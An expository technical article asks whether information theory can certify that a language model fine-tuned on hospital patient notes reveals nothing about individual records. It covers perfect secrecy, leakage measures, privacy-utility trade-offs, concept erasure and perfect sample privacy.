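# Perfect privacy and language models: can information theory certify that outputs reveal nothing about training records?

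## Perfect secrecy and what it would mean for a trained model

In information theory, perfect privacy means that a release is statistically independent of a secret, so seeing the release does not change anyone's beliefs about the secret. For a language model, the secret lies in the training records, and the release is everything the model's users receive. The condition comes from the theory of ciphers, where there is a known way to meet it. It is less clear whether anyone can meet it for a trained model, and prove that they have, while keeping the model useful.

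A hospital might adapt a language model to its patient notes and offer the model to outside clinics, insurers and researchers. It wants the model to learn how its doctors recognize and treat disease, without letting outsiders learn anything about any one patient's note. Can the hospital certify that the model's answers reveal nothing about that note?

*Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case much like this hospital's. The researchers continued the training of Qwen3.5-9B, a general-purpose language model, on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients of 192 small American family practices. They then prompted it with what a billing clerk or a relative might know: the patient's name and date of birth, the date of the last visit, the doctor's name and the location of the practice. In 95.9% of cases, the model's answer contained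 at least one run of 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) copied from that patient's notes. The researchers left names in the training data and tested the model before any of the further tuning that a commercial chatbot gets, which could make the rate of copying higher or lower. Still, for a model trained in the ordinary way, the answer to the hospital's question is clearly no.

### Measuring what a release reveals

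Some definitions first. The entropy of a secret S is the uncertainty about it before anyone sees anything, in bits:

H(S) = −Σ P(s) log₂ P(s)

A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy. A fact that everyone already knows has none. The conditional entropy H(S|R) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once an observer has seen the release R. Mutual information is the difference:

I(S;R) = H(S) − H(S|R)

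It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when S and R are independent, meaning that P(s, r) = P(s)P(r) for every pair of values. "Leakage" means this quantity unless stated otherwise.

The smallest useful example has one bit. Let S be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the release R be a copy of S that is flipped with probability q. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) works through this case, and the leakage is 1 − h(q), where h(q) is the entropy of the flip. With no flipping, R reveals the whole bit. At q = 1/4, the leakage falls to about 0.19 bits. At q = 1/2, it reaches zero because R is independent of S, which also makes R useless for learning S.

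A small nonzero bound on leakage can still allow full disclosure. In the family-practice data, about 1% of the patients had HIV, so a patient's HIV status has an entropy of about 0.08 bits for someone who knows only that rate. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the secret, so a model that disclosed every patient's status would still satisfy a guarantee of "less than 0.1 bits about HIV status". The number is small because it is an average, and the observer's best guess was already right for about 99 patients in 100. Mutual information of exactly zero rules out even a rare output that reveals something about a patient's status.

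### From the notes to the weights to the answers

Write D = (X₁, …, Xₙ) for the training records, θ for the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and R for the transcript of all answers to all questions. Training turns D into θ, and the model then produces R from θ. If R depends on D only through θ, the three form a Markov chain, D → θ → R, and the data-processing inequality applies:

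I(D;R) ≤ I(D;θ)

Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, gives a short proof. The weights θ and transcript R together carry I(D;θ) + I(D;R|θ) bits about the data D. The second term is zero because anyone who holds the weights learns nothing more about D from text that the weights produced. The transcript alone can't carry more information about D than the weights and transcript together, so I(D;R) ≤ I(D;θ).

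This helps the hospital in one direction, because a bound on what the weights contain covers any number of prompts, however clever. It also covers an attacker who steals the weights and analyzes them or trains them further on other text.

However, a transcript that leaks nothing does not guarantee that the weights leak nothing. Suppose the weights contain a complete copy of a note, but the hospital's software replaces every answer with the same refusal. The transcript then leaks nothing about the note, but anyone who obtained the weights would have all of it. More realistically, a hospital might bound the leakage from a thousand questions. That bound would not cover question 1,001 or a stolen copy of the weights.

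The chain is also easy to break by accident. If the system looks up patient notes while it composes an answer, R depends on D directly. R also depends directly on D if a filter compares each draft with the notes and blocks verbatim copies. A blocked answer is then evidence that the text was in the notes, and a bound on θ does not limit this leak.

Leakage also depends on what an observer already knows. Side information connected to the weights only through D can't raise the leakage about the whole data set above I(D;θ), but it can raise the leakage about a single record. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair bits about two patients, and let R be a release that shows only whether they differ. R is independent of X₁ and of X₂ taken separately, but an observer who knows X₂ can work out X₁ from R, so I(X₁;R) = 0 while I(X₁;R|X₂) = 1 bit.

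### Shannon's condition and the one-time pad

The same arithmetic, with one of the two bits serving as a key, gives an unbreakable cipher. Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), considered a sender who turns a message M into a ciphertext C with a key K that the receiver also holds. An enemy intercepts C, has unlimited time and computing power, and knows everything about the system except which key the sender picked. Shannon called the system perfectly secret if, for every message m and ciphertext c,

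P(M = m | C = c) = P(M = m)

and he required this whatever the prior probabilities of the messages happened to be. By Bayes' theorem the condition is equivalent to P(C = c | M = m) = P(C = c): every message must be equally likely to produce any given ciphertext. The prior has dropped out. A sender can check the second form by looking at the cipher alone, without any view about what the enemy believes.

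Shannon's smallest case has two messages, "yes" and "no", and two equally likely keys. The first key turns "yes" into 0 and "no" into 1, and the second does the reverse. Suppose the enemy thinks "yes" has a 90% chance, then intercepts a 0. Either message would have produced a 0 with probability one half, so the enemy still puts the chance of "yes" at 90%. The receiver, who has the key, knows the message for certain. This is the one-time pad on one bit, and longer messages use a fresh key bit for each message bit.

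The key has to be properly random. If the sender picks the first key 70% of the time, an intercepted 0 moves the enemy from 90% to about 95.5%. It also has to be fresh. Two ciphertexts made with the same key bit reveal whether the two messages were equal, even though each ciphertext taken separately is independent of its message. (A hospital that checks its model one answer at a time can fall into the same trap, which is why R has to stand for the whole transcript.)

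The price is a long key. Perfect secrecy means that the ciphertext removes no uncertainty about the message, so H(M|C) = H(M). The receiver must be able to decipher, so H(M|C,K) = 0. Put the two together:

H(M) = H(M|C) ≤ H(M,K|C) = H(K|C) + H(M|C,K) = H(K|C) ≤ H(K)

The first inequality holds because uncertainty about a pair is at least the uncertainty about either member. The last holds because seeing the ciphertext can't, on average, increase uncertainty about the key. So the key needs at least as much entropy as the message. All the secrecy comes from the receiver knowing a key that the enemy doesn't, so the key's entropy limits how many bits can be kept secret.

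### The user is also the eavesdropper

An attacker can be one of the hospital's customers, so customers don't know anything that an attacker can't. The hospital should encrypt its connections and the disks that hold the weights, but this protects the model only from third parties, because customers have to be able to read the answers to their questions.

Cynthia Dwork, in *Differential Privacy* (2006), compares the adversary of a statistical database to an eavesdropper and the user to the intended recipient of a message, but no decryption key separates the two, so "they are one and the same". The database therefore can't be made useless to the adversary, as a ciphertext is, without becoming useless to everybody. Sankar, Rajagopalan and Poor, in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Privacy* (2010), conclude that secret keys and the other advantages that secrecy techniques exploit are unavailable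 for databases, since the same data that informs a user can expose the people it describes. In *Privacy Against Statistical Inference* (2012), du Pin Calmon and Fawaz also treat the analyst as both legitimate receiver and curious adversary, and look for the release that leaks least for a required level of usefulness.

*Perfect Secrecy in the Wild* (Cavounidis, 2025) generalizes Shannon's theorem by allowing the receiver's private knowledge to be any signal, including one correlated with the secret. The sender can let the receiver recover the secret exactly, while an eavesdropper learns nothing, if and only if the sum of P(y|s) over all possible secrets s is at most one for every value y of the signal. A member of the public who uses the hospital's model has no key or other private signal, which is equivalent to a signal with a single value y that occurs with probability one under every secret.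 The sum then equals the number of possible secrets, so the condition fails whenever there are two or more.

That rules out a release that both conveys the secret to its users and hides it from them. The hospital is less constrained, because its customers don't need the secret. They want to know which antibiotic works for a given infection, and once the model has learned that, nobody needs a particular patient's note. Useful knowledge and leakage come through the same answers, but they needn't be the same information. The hope for perfect privacy rests on this difference between what users want to know and what patients want kept private.

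It matters what the hospital declares secret. Suppose it applied Shannon's condition with the whole data set as the message. Then P(R = r | D = d) would have to be the same for every possible data set d, and the model would give the same distribution of answers whether the hospital had trained it on its own notes, on another hospital's or on blank pages. This is achievable, but it would make training pointless. A useful model cannot fully meet this condition, and researchers relax it in different ways. Some name a particular secret S and require only that the release be independent of S. Differential privacy limits how much one person's participation can change the probability of any output. PAC privacy bounds the mutual information between the data and the output under a specified prior over the data.

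### What a certificate might exclude

"Reveals nothing about a patient's note" can mean at least four different things, and a hospital could truthfully certify one while failing another.

The narrowest is that nobody can extract the note word for word. Extraction means obtaining a memorized record from a model's outputs, and testers usually look for it by matching long strings in those outputs against the training data. Matching can overcount, because a model that had never seen a given patient's note might well produce the same template text. In the test with appointment details, Ronaghi and colleagues found that 36% of the copied tokens were template text, such as the standard list of symptoms a patient doesn't have, and that 45% of the copied passages occurred in more than one patient's notes. Matching can also undercount, since it misses a diagnosis that the model paraphrases.

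A stricter certificate would rule out membership inference, which means guessing from the release whether a given record was in the training set. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) describes an established test that compares the model's score on a record with the scores of reference models, some trained with that record and some without it. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (Nemecek, 2025), a preliminary study, found limited but measurable leakage of this kind.

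Revealing that a person's notes were in a training set is sometimes harmless, but it can also reveal a diagnosis. The family-practice researchers deliberately restricted their training set to patients with at least one of six sensitive diagnoses, including HIV, abortion and bipolar disorder, so anyone who learns that a person's notes were in the set also learns that the person has one of the six. Shannon acknowledged a similar problem in a footnote, where he wrote that a purist might object that the enemy at least finds out there was a message. He proposed including a blank among the possible messages and enciphering it when there was nothing to send. The hospital's equivalent would be a model whose answers have the same probabilities with the patient's note as without it.

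Attribute inference is the recovery of a particular fact about a person, however it is worded. The tester has to distinguish between what the model learned from the patient's own notes and what it could have guessed. Ronaghi and colleagues did this by comparing patients in the training set with patients outside it, matched on age, sex and number of notes. They scored the model by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random patient with the diagnosis above a random patient without it (0.5 is guessing). Prompts with only public details, such as age and occupation, gave no difference between the two groups. With the appointment details, the score for HIV was 0.82, which was 0.32 higher than for the matched outsiders, so the outsiders scored about chance. The score for abortion was 0.91 and the gap was 0.29, so the outsiders scored roughly 0.62. If that 0.62 is more than noise, some of the model's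 success came from population patterns that it could apply to people whose notes it had never seen.

*The Promise of Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2011) gives the example of a smoker called Mary, whose insurance premiums rise after a study finds that smoking causes cancer. Her premiums would rise whether or not she was in the study, so the finding harmed her, not her participation. The finding may also help her if it persuades her to quit. A hospital that had to certify that its product allowed no inference about Mary would have to suppress such findings, which would leave it with little to sell.

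The broadest certificate excludes any statistical dependence between the release and the data. This also rules out what *Securing AI Systems* (2025) calls property inference, the recovery of facts about the data set as a whole, such as the share of patients from one demographic group. If the answers are independent of D, they cannot help anyone with extraction, membership inference or attribute inference. An answer might still match a line in somebody's note, but only by coincidence. However, the general medical facts the hospital wanted to teach its model are also properties of the data set, so the answers could not depend on those either.

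### Full utility

Utility needs a definition as strict as the one for privacy. Let W be the general fact the model should learn, such as the true recovery rate under some treatment. The data D is a sample that reflects W, so W → D → θ → R is a Markov chain, and the data-processing inequality limits how much any release R can convey about W: I(W;R) ≤ I(W;D). Full utility means the two sides are equal, so the release keeps all the information the data held about W. W may still be uncertain if the data didn't determine it.

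This is a demanding standard, and authors who write about perfect privacy often require less. *On Perfect Privacy and Maximal Correlation* (Rassouli and Gündüz, 2017) calls perfect privacy feasible when some release is independent of the secret S but not of the useful data Y, so the release only has to carry some information about Y. The choice of useful quantity also matters. If the customers want exactly Y, full utility requires releasing Y along with whatever it reveals about S, but if they want only W, a summary can be enough.

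Statisticians call a summary with full utility a sufficient statistic. For example, suppose that 100 patients each recover or don't, independently, and that W is one of two possible recovery rates, neither of them 0 or 1. The number of recoveries then contains all the information about W that is in the 100 records, and knowing which patients recovered adds nothing.

So the hospital could publish the count and discard the records. For an observer who already knows that the true recovery rate is one half, the exact count for 100 patients carries about 0.007 bits about whether any particular patient recovered, compared with one bit from that patient's own record. With only two patients, the count carries half a bit, because half the time both had the same outcome and the count reveals both outcomes.

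In this example, no release can keep full utility and bring the 0.007 bits down to zero. To keep all the information about W, a release has to give its reader the same odds between the two rates as the full data would. Each possible count gives different odds, so the reader can infer the count from the odds, and the count reveals the 0.007 bits.

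## The Calmon-Fawaz trade-off and when leakage can be zero

In the example of the 100 patients, the hospital couldn't avoid some leakage, because it wanted to publish a count of the same outcomes it wanted to hide. Its problem is often easier, because a few facts in a patient's note, such as HIV status, are much more sensitive than the rest. The hospital could treat one of these facts as the secret S and release as much of the rest as possible in a form independent of S.

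This goal is attractive because independence from S also protects anything computed from S, and because nobody has to agree on how to measure leakage. As Calmon, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2017) point out in *Principal Inertia Components and Applications*, every measure that is zero only under independence leads to the same conclusion.

The guarantee also carries over to anything built from R. Suppose the hospital rewrote its notes so that the new text was independent of S, then trained a model on that text and nothing else connected to S. By the data-processing inequality, the model's weights and all its answers would also be independent of S. The hospital could prove this by analyzing the rewriting step, without testing the model.

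### The trade-off between utility and leakage

The standard framework for this problem comes from du Pin Calmon and Fawaz. The release R depends on the secret S only through the useful data Y, so S → Y → R is a Markov chain. The hospital chooses a privacy mapping, which gives the probability P(r|y) of each release r for each possible value y of the data. The observer knows this mapping and the joint distribution P(S,Y), much as Shannon's enemy knows everything about the cipher except the key.

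The observer states a belief about S as a probability distribution q, and pays a cost that depends on the true value s. Under log loss the cost is −log₂ q(s). An observer who gave the truth a probability of one half pays 1 bit, and one who gave it one eighth pays 3 bits. Before the release, the best choice of q is the prior, and the expected cost is H(S). After seeing r, the best choice is P(S|R = r), and the expected cost is H(S|R = r). On average, the release saves the observer

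H(S) − H(S|R) = I(S;R)

This is the average information leakage. It gives mutual information a concrete meaning, as the amount by which a rational observer's guesses improve. The framework also has a maximum information leakage, which scores the single most revealing output:

max over r of [H(S) − H(S|R = r)]

Suppose S is a fair bit, and a model gives an answer that reveals nothing about S 999 times in 1,000 but reveals S the other time. The average leakage is 0.001 bits and the maximum leakage is 1 bit.

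Maximum leakage works less well for rare conditions. HIV status in the family practices had an entropy of only about 0.08 bits. An output that raises a patient's chance from 1% to 50% leaves the observer with 1 bit of uncertainty, so the formula gives that output −0.92 bits. The value is negative because the observer is less certain than before, yet the patient has good reason to object. Information privacy, a stricter condition in the same paper, covers this case. It requires that no output multiply or divide the probability of any secret value by more than e^ε, and a jump from 1% to 50% would need an ε of at least 3.9. Du Pin Calmon and Fawaz call this condition unwieldy, though they think it captures the ultimate goal of privacy. All three measures are zero exactly when R is independent of S.

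For utility, the hospital picks a distortion function d(y,r), which describes how bad it is to receive r when the data is y, and a limit Δ on the average distortion. It then looks for the mapping that minimizes I(S;R) within that limit. This turns out to be a convex program, so a standard solver can find the global minimum. The probability of a release given the secret is a linear function of the mapping,

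P(r|s) = Σ P(y|s) P(r|y), summed over y,

and for a fixed prior, I(S;R) is a convex function of P(r|s). The distortion limit is linear too. For maximum leakage the solver works the other way round: it fixes a cap on leakage, finds the smallest distortion possible under that cap, and adjusts the cap until the distortion equals Δ.

For example, let S and Y be bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, that agree 90% of the time. Releasing Y unchanged leaks 0.53 bits about S. If the hospital can tolerate a wrong value of Y in 10% of cases, its best mapping flips Y at random 10% of the time, which reduces the leakage to 0.32 bits. The leakage reaches zero only when the mapping flips Y half the time, which makes R independent of Y.

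The program needs a variable for every pair of values y and r. A note of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible values, so a hospital could solve the program for a few coded fields but not for free text. The program also needs the true P(S,Y), since a mapping that is optimal for the wrong prior can leak more than the program calculates.

The choice of secret matters even more. If Y is a function of S, then I(S;R) = I(Y;R) for every mapping, so each bit of utility costs exactly one bit of leakage. The reason is that S fixes Y, and R depends on nothing else about S. A hospital that names its whole data set as the secret and a statistic of that data set as the useful data is in this position. (The same paper constructs a case in which differential privacy permits arbitrarily large leakage by this measure.)

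### When leakage can be zero

Sometimes a mapping can bring the leakage to zero and still be useful. Suppose Y is a patient's age band, the three bands are equally common, and their HIV rates are 1%, 2% and 3%, in order of age. Publishing the band would reveal something about HIV status, but the hospital could publish only whether the patient is in the middle band. The chance of HIV is 2% in the middle band and also 2% in the outer two combined, since they average 1% and 3%. The release is therefore independent of HIV status, and it carries 0.92 of the 1.58 bits in Y.

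The general rule treats P(S|Y) as a matrix in which each column lists the probabilities of the secret values given one value of Y. Perfect privacy with some utility is feasible exactly when the columns are linearly dependent, which means that some weighted sum of them is zero with weights that aren't all zero. In the age example the weights are 1, −2 and 1, because the middle column is the average of the outer two.

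The proof is short. A release r changes the observer's belief about the data from P(Y) to P(Y|r). To get the belief about the secret, multiply by the matrix. So the belief about S stays the same exactly when the difference v = P(Y|r) − P(Y) satisfies

P(S|Y) v = 0

If the columns are linearly independent, the only solution is v = 0, and R reveals nothing about Y. If they are dependent, there is a nonzero solution v, whose entries add up to zero because each column of the matrix adds up to one. The hospital can then use two equally likely outputs that move the belief about Y to P(Y) + αv and P(Y) − αv, with α small enough to keep every probability positive. These two beliefs average to P(Y), as required, and both leave the belief about S unchanged.

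Asoodeh, Alajaji and Linder, in *Notes on Information-Theoretic Privacy*, trace the condition to earlier work by Berger and Yeung, who called it weak independence. They also prove that it always fails when S and Y are both binary and dependent. If there are only two age bands, with HIV rates of 1% and 3%, any hint about a patient's band changes the probability that the patient has HIV. But the condition always holds when Y has more possible values than S, because a matrix with more columns than rows has linearly dependent columns. A note has far more possible values than HIV status does, so a hospital can always release something about its notes with zero leakage. It is harder to determine how much the hospital can release and whether anyone would want it.

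Calmon and colleagues restate the condition in terms of principal inertia components, which are squared correlations between functions of S and functions of Y. The largest comes from the best-correlated pair of functions, and each later one comes from the best-correlated pair that is uncorrelated with the earlier pairs. If Y has no more values than S, perfect privacy with some utility is feasible exactly when the smallest component is zero. Some non-constant function f(Y) then has an average of zero for every value of S. The hospital releases a coin toss that lands heads with probability ½ + c·f(Y), for a small constant c. The probability of heads is then exactly one half for every value of S.

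For n independent pairs (S₁,Y₁), …, (Sₙ,Yₙ) with the same distribution, the smallest component is the n-th power of the smallest component for one pair. This component is an upper bound on the best achievable ratio of leakage to utility, so the ratio falls exponentially as n grows. Calmon and colleagues compare this to hiding a needle in a haystack.

But the release that achieves such a ratio may be useless. For example, if ten patients each have the two bits that agree 90% of the time, the hospital could publish only whether the number of ones among the ten values of Y is odd or even. This carries one full bit about the data and leaks only about 0.008 bits about the ten secrets, but a doctor would probably have no use for it. I(Y;R) measures how much information R carries about Y regardless of how useful it is, which is a good reason to prefer a distortion function that reflects the users'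 needs.

### Finding the best release

In *On Perfect Privacy and Maximal Correlation*, Rassouli and Gündüz show that a linear program gives the most information a release can carry at zero leakage. They work through an example with two secret values and four data values. The last three columns of the table give the optimal mapping.

| Y | P(Y) | P(S = 1 given Y) | Output a | Output b | Output c |
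|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 94.2% | 5.8% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 90.7% | 0 | 9.3% |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Before the release, the observer gives S = 1 a probability of 0.4625. Every output must leave that probability unchanged, so no output can identify a single value of Y. An output can narrow Y down to two values if the probability of S = 1 is above 0.4625 for one and below it for the other. Values 1 and 2 work, with weights 0.675 and 0.325, because 0.675 × 0.3 + 0.325 × 0.8 = 0.4625. The pairs 1 and 3, 2 and 4, and 3 and 4 also work. Values 1 and 4 don't work because both probabilities are below 0.4625, and neither do values 2 and 3, because both are above it.

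These four mixtures are the corners of the region of allowed beliefs about Y. Because entropy is concave, an optimal release needs only the corners, where the remaining uncertainty is lowest. The linear program computes how often to use each corner, given that the beliefs must average back to P(Y). In this example, the solution uses the mixture of 1 and 2 about 70% of the time, two others about 15% of the time each, and never the mixture of 3 and 4.

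The data has an entropy of 1.75 bits, and the optimal release carries 0.915 of them. (Rassouli and Gündüz report 0.9063, but the probabilities in their example give 0.9153.) A user who guesses Y from the release is wrong 27.9% of the time, compared with 50% for a user who always guesses the most common value. With a different objective, the linear program can minimize this error rate or the mean squared error directly.

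### The ceiling on utility

There is a limit that no mapping can beat, even one that sees S as well as Y. If R is independent of S, then

I(Y;R) ≤ I(S,Y;R)
= I(S;R) + I(Y;R|S)
= I(Y;R|S) ≤ H(Y|S)

The first line holds because a pair carries at least as much information as either of its members, the second applies the chain rule, and the third uses I(S;R) = 0. The release can therefore carry no more information about Y than the uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows S.

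So releasing all of Y with perfect privacy would require H(Y) ≤ H(Y|S), which holds only if Y is independent of S. *Information-Theoretic Privacy-Preserving Schemes Based On Perfect Privacy* (Rassouli and Gündüz, 2023) extends the limit to releases with some leakage. If the hospital allows ε bits of leakage, the utility is at most ε + H(Y|S), so each bit of leakage raises the bound by only one bit.

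How close a release can come to the ceiling depends on how the secret S is related to the data Y. Calmon and colleagues describe the two extremes. If Y consists of S and a separate part V that is independent of S, the hospital can delete S, publish V and reach the ceiling exactly. This would be possible for a form whose HIV field is unrelated to the other fields. At the other extreme, if Y is a function of S, H(Y|S) is zero, and so is the utility of any release with zero leakage.

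Most data is in between, and requiring exactly zero leakage can then lose a surprising amount of utility. In the four-value example, the ceiling is 1.62 bits (the paper prints 1.3061, which again doesn't match its probabilities), but the best zero-leakage release carries only 0.915 bits. In the age example, the band and HIV status share only 0.0026 bits, so the ceiling is 1.58 bits, almost all of Y. But the best zero-leakage release based on the age band alone carries 0.92 bits, so the hospital loses 0.67 bits of utility to remove 0.0026 bits of leakage. If it can accept that a patient's apparent chance of HIV moves between 1% and 3%, it would do better to publish the band.

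Customers who want only the general fact W can still get full utility if the data has a sufficient statistic for W that is independent of S.

### Letting the mapping see the secret

The hospital can do much better in the age example if it uses each patient's HIV status when it prepares the release. It reports the true band for everyone except 34% of the HIV patients in the oldest band, whom it reports as being in the youngest. The reported bands then have the same distribution for patients with and without HIV, so the release is independent of HIV status. Only about one patient in 300 gets a false band, and the release carries about 1.56 bits, against a ceiling of 1.58.

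Continuous data can make this access essential. Rassouli and Gündüz prove that if S and Y are jointly Gaussian and correlated, a mapping that uses only Y can't reveal anything about Y without leaking information about S. If an observer knows Y, their belief about S is a bell curve of fixed width whose center moves in proportion to Y. If they are uncertain about Y, their belief about S is a blurred, rescaled copy of their belief about Y. This blurring never makes two different beliefs identical, so any change in the belief about Y also changes the belief about S.

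If the mapping takes S as an input, it can subtract the part of Y that is predictable from S and publish the remainder. When S and Y have correlation ρ, the remainder carries −log₂|ρ| bits about Y, which is 1 bit at a correlation of 0.5 and 0.15 bits at 0.9.

The negative result also depends on how finely the hospital records the secret. If it recorded S in ten bands and Y in a hundred, the matrix would have more columns than rows, and zero leakage would be possible again without access to S. But the guarantee would cover only the band, and the release could still reveal where a patient's value fell within the band.

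To use the secret, the hospital has to know each patient's HIV status, which it may not if the drugs in the note only imply it. The exact calculation also becomes much larger. Rassouli and Gündüz show that the linear program can have as many variables as the number of data values raised to the power of the number of secret values, or 10²⁰ for 100 data values and 10 secret values. They give a faster algorithm, which is optimal when the secret is binary. In that case the best mapping depends on how the data is distributed for each secret value but not on how common each value is, so the hospital wouldn't need to know the overall rate of HIV.

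### Erasing a concept from a language model's representations

Language models turn a text into a list of numbers, called a representation or embedding, which other software can use in place of the text. Embeddings of people's writing often reveal their gender or religion. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025), by researchers at the University of North Carolina and Google, applies the theory above to removing such information. The concept to be erased is S, the original embedding is Y and the erased embedding is R. The aim is to make I(S;R) zero and get I(Y;R) as close as possible to H(Y|S).

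In a simple example, two groups are equally common and each has two equally likely embeddings, y₁ and y₂ in the first and y₃ and y₄ in the second. The erasure function sends y₁ and y₃ to one output, and y₂ and y₄ to another. The output shows an embedding's position within its group but not which group it came from. It keeps one of the original two bits, which equals the ceiling H(Y|S).

This works whenever the groups have the same list of probabilities attached to different embeddings. If the lists differ, the method picks a common output distribution and randomly matches each group's embeddings to outputs, with probabilities chosen so that every group's outputs follow that distribution. The leakage is still zero, but several embeddings in a group may share an output, which lowers the utility. To limit this loss, the method searches for a minimum entropy coupling, the matching with the least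 randomness. Finding the exact one is computationally hard, but a greedy algorithm gets within 0.53 bits of the minimum.

On synthetic three-dimensional data whose groups had equal distributions, the method reached the ceiling with no measured leakage. Earlier linear methods, which remove directions a linear classifier could use, kept more information about the embeddings but left the concept recoverable. Earlier nonlinear methods removed the concept but lost much utility.

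The researchers then erased gender from GloVe word embeddings and religion from OpenAI text-embedding-3-large embeddings of online comments. On the word embeddings, the method leaked less than all the alternatives, and its utility was similar to that of the nonlinear ones. On the comments, it also improved privacy at similar utility, and a toxicity classifier trained on the erased embeddings was fairer across religions, with a small increase in error.

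The zero-leakage proof assumes that the set of possible embeddings is finite, that their probabilities are known, and that no embedding occurs in more than one group. A finite set is reasonable for a list of English words but much less so for comments, where the embedding has 3,072 dimensions and almost every text is new. The researchers had to estimate the distributions from samples, which they acknowledge may be difficult when data is scarce. The zero-leakage result therefore applies to the estimated distribution, which may differ from the true one. On the synthetic data, they measured leakage by training a classifier to recover the concept. This gives only a lower bound, so a better classifier might find more leakage.

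The theory also doesn't require embeddings with the same output to have similar meanings. If all the embeddings in each group are equally likely, any one-to-one matching between the groups reaches the ceiling, including one that pairs the embedding of a recipe with that of a threat. The good results on toxicity suggest the method didn't do this much damage in practice, but the bound on mutual information doesn't rule it out.

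### Hiding everything except the task

Concept erasure hides one named attribute. A more ambitious goal is to hide every attribute except the one a service needs. Several researchers have proposed representations based on the principle of least privilege from computer security, which gives each program only the access its job requires. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) gives the first formal definition of this goal and proves that it conflicts with usefulness.

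In their setting a user has a record Y, such as a photograph, and sends a representation R of it to a company that wants to predict a label T, such as whether the person is smiling. The company will learn the label, so whatever the label reveals about other attributes is unavoidable. The researchers call this fundamental leakage, and it can be unwelcome in itself. In their face data, the label "attractive" was correlated with gender, so a service that learned one also learned something about the other. Their definition sets this part aside, and requires that for every attribute S,

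log₂ ( Pr[best guess of S from R and T is right] / Pr[best guess of S from T alone is right] ) ≤ γ

With γ = 1, the representation could at most double the company's success rate for any attribute. The worst case over all attributes is called maximal leakage. It differs from the maximum leakage in the Calmon-Fawaz framework, which is the worst case over outputs for a fixed secret.

The main theorem assumes that every label has some chance of being correct for every record, as can happen when people disagree about whether a face is smiling. Under that assumption, I(T;R) can't exceed γ. A representation that carries half a bit about the task must therefore multiply the company's success rate by at least 1.41 for some attribute.

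R is computed from the record alone, so P(r|y,t) = P(r|y). At γ = 0, perfect least privilege means that the record has no further effect on R once the label is known, so P(r|y,t) = P(r|t). Therefore P(r|y) = P(r|t) for every possible pair of record and label. If all pairs are possible, then for each r this probability is the same for all records and labels, so the representation is independent of the record.

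The result depends on this assumption. If the label is a function of the record, the user's device can compute the label and send only that, which achieves γ = 0 with full utility. Among medical labels, whether a note mentions penicillin is a function of its text, but whether the patient has early dementia usually isn't.

The theorem also doesn't imply that the leaked attribute is harmful. For example, if the device sends only its best guess of an uncertain label, it already violates the definition, because the guess is an attribute of the record that the true label doesn't determine. But the company has learned little that it didn't need. Whether a useful representation leaks something people care about is therefore an empirical question.

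Stadler and colleagues tested it on LFWA+, a set of 13,143 face photographs, using each of 12 attributes in turn as the task and as the attacker's target. For every task, the representation from an ordinarily trained image network let the attacker gain more on some other attribute than the company gained on the task. With "smiling" as the task, for example, the representation helped the attacker predict whether the person was white. They then retrained the networks to hide the attribute that had leaked most. Its leakage fell, but another attribute leaked instead, which they call a "whack-a-mole" effect. They found the same conflict in tabular data and in the gradient updates that users share when they train a model together. They didn't test language models, although the theorem applies to any representation.

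So a proof that a release hides HIV status doesn't show that it also hides abortion or bipolar disorder. The hospital can treat all six sensitive diagnoses as a single secret S, since hiding each one separately could still reveal how they are related. Adding a fact to S either lowers the ceiling H(Y|S) or leaves it unchanged. If S includes the patient's whole note, then S = Y, the ceiling is zero, and a release with zero leakage can't carry any information about the note.

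## Outputs that are independent of every single record

A release that is independent of each patient's note can still carry information about many notes taken together, and Rassouli, Rosas and Gündüz (2019), in *Data Disclosure under Perfect Sample Privacy*, build a privacy standard on this fact. A release R satisfies perfect sample privacy if

I(Xᵢ;R) = 0 for every record Xᵢ

An observer who knows only the prior then can't use R to improve a guess about any single patient. This is the closest formal match to perfect privacy with full utility, because some releases meet both conditions exactly.

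If outputs were independent of the whole data set D, training would be pointless. Independence from each record is a weaker condition, because a variable can be independent of X₁ and of X₂ but not of the pair. One such variable is the exclusive or (XOR, written X₁⊕X₂) of the two fair bits in the earlier example. It shows whether the bits differ, which is one bit of information about the pair.

If the hospital's customers want to know exactly that, they get full utility and each patient gets perfect sample privacy. The same method works for larger numbers. If X₁ and X₂ are independent and each is equally likely to be any number from 1 to M, the hospital can publish the remainder when their sum is divided by M.

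Other questions can be answered less fully. Suppose two patients each independently have a condition with probability one half, and the customers want to know whether both have it. The answer has an entropy of 0.81 bits. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, calculate how much of that a release can convey. After any output, the observer must still give each patient a 50% chance of having the condition, so the probabilities they assign to the data sets 00, 01, 10 and 11 must have the form (t, ½−t, ½−t, t). The two extremes are t = 0, where the patients differ, and t = ½, where they are the same, so the best release is again the XOR. If it shows that the patients differ, the answer is no, but if it shows that they are the same, the answer is equally likely to be yes or no. The release therefore conveys 0.31 of the 0.81 bits.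 Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *An operational information decomposition via synergistic disclosure*, show that this share falls as the two records become more correlated.

### Releasing almost the whole data set

Rassouli and colleagues prove that, as the number of records n grows, the share of a data set's entropy H(D) that a release can carry under perfect sample privacy tends to one. This holds if each record has at most M possible values and the entropy per record, H(D)/n, approaches a positive number.

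The proof counts how many data sets remain possible after the release. The observer's belief is a list of probabilities, one for each possible data set. If the records are n bits, perfect sample privacy imposes n equations on this list, one for each record, and the requirement that the probabilities add up to one makes n + 1. The best release uses only the corners of the region of allowed beliefs, as in the four-value example of the previous section, and a corner of a region defined by n + 1 equations has at most n + 1 nonzero probabilities. So each output narrows the possibilities to at most n + 1 data sets, and

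H(D|R) ≤ log₂(n + 1)

For records with M possible values, the bound is log₂(nM). The hidden part grows only with the logarithm of n, but H(D) grows in proportion to n.

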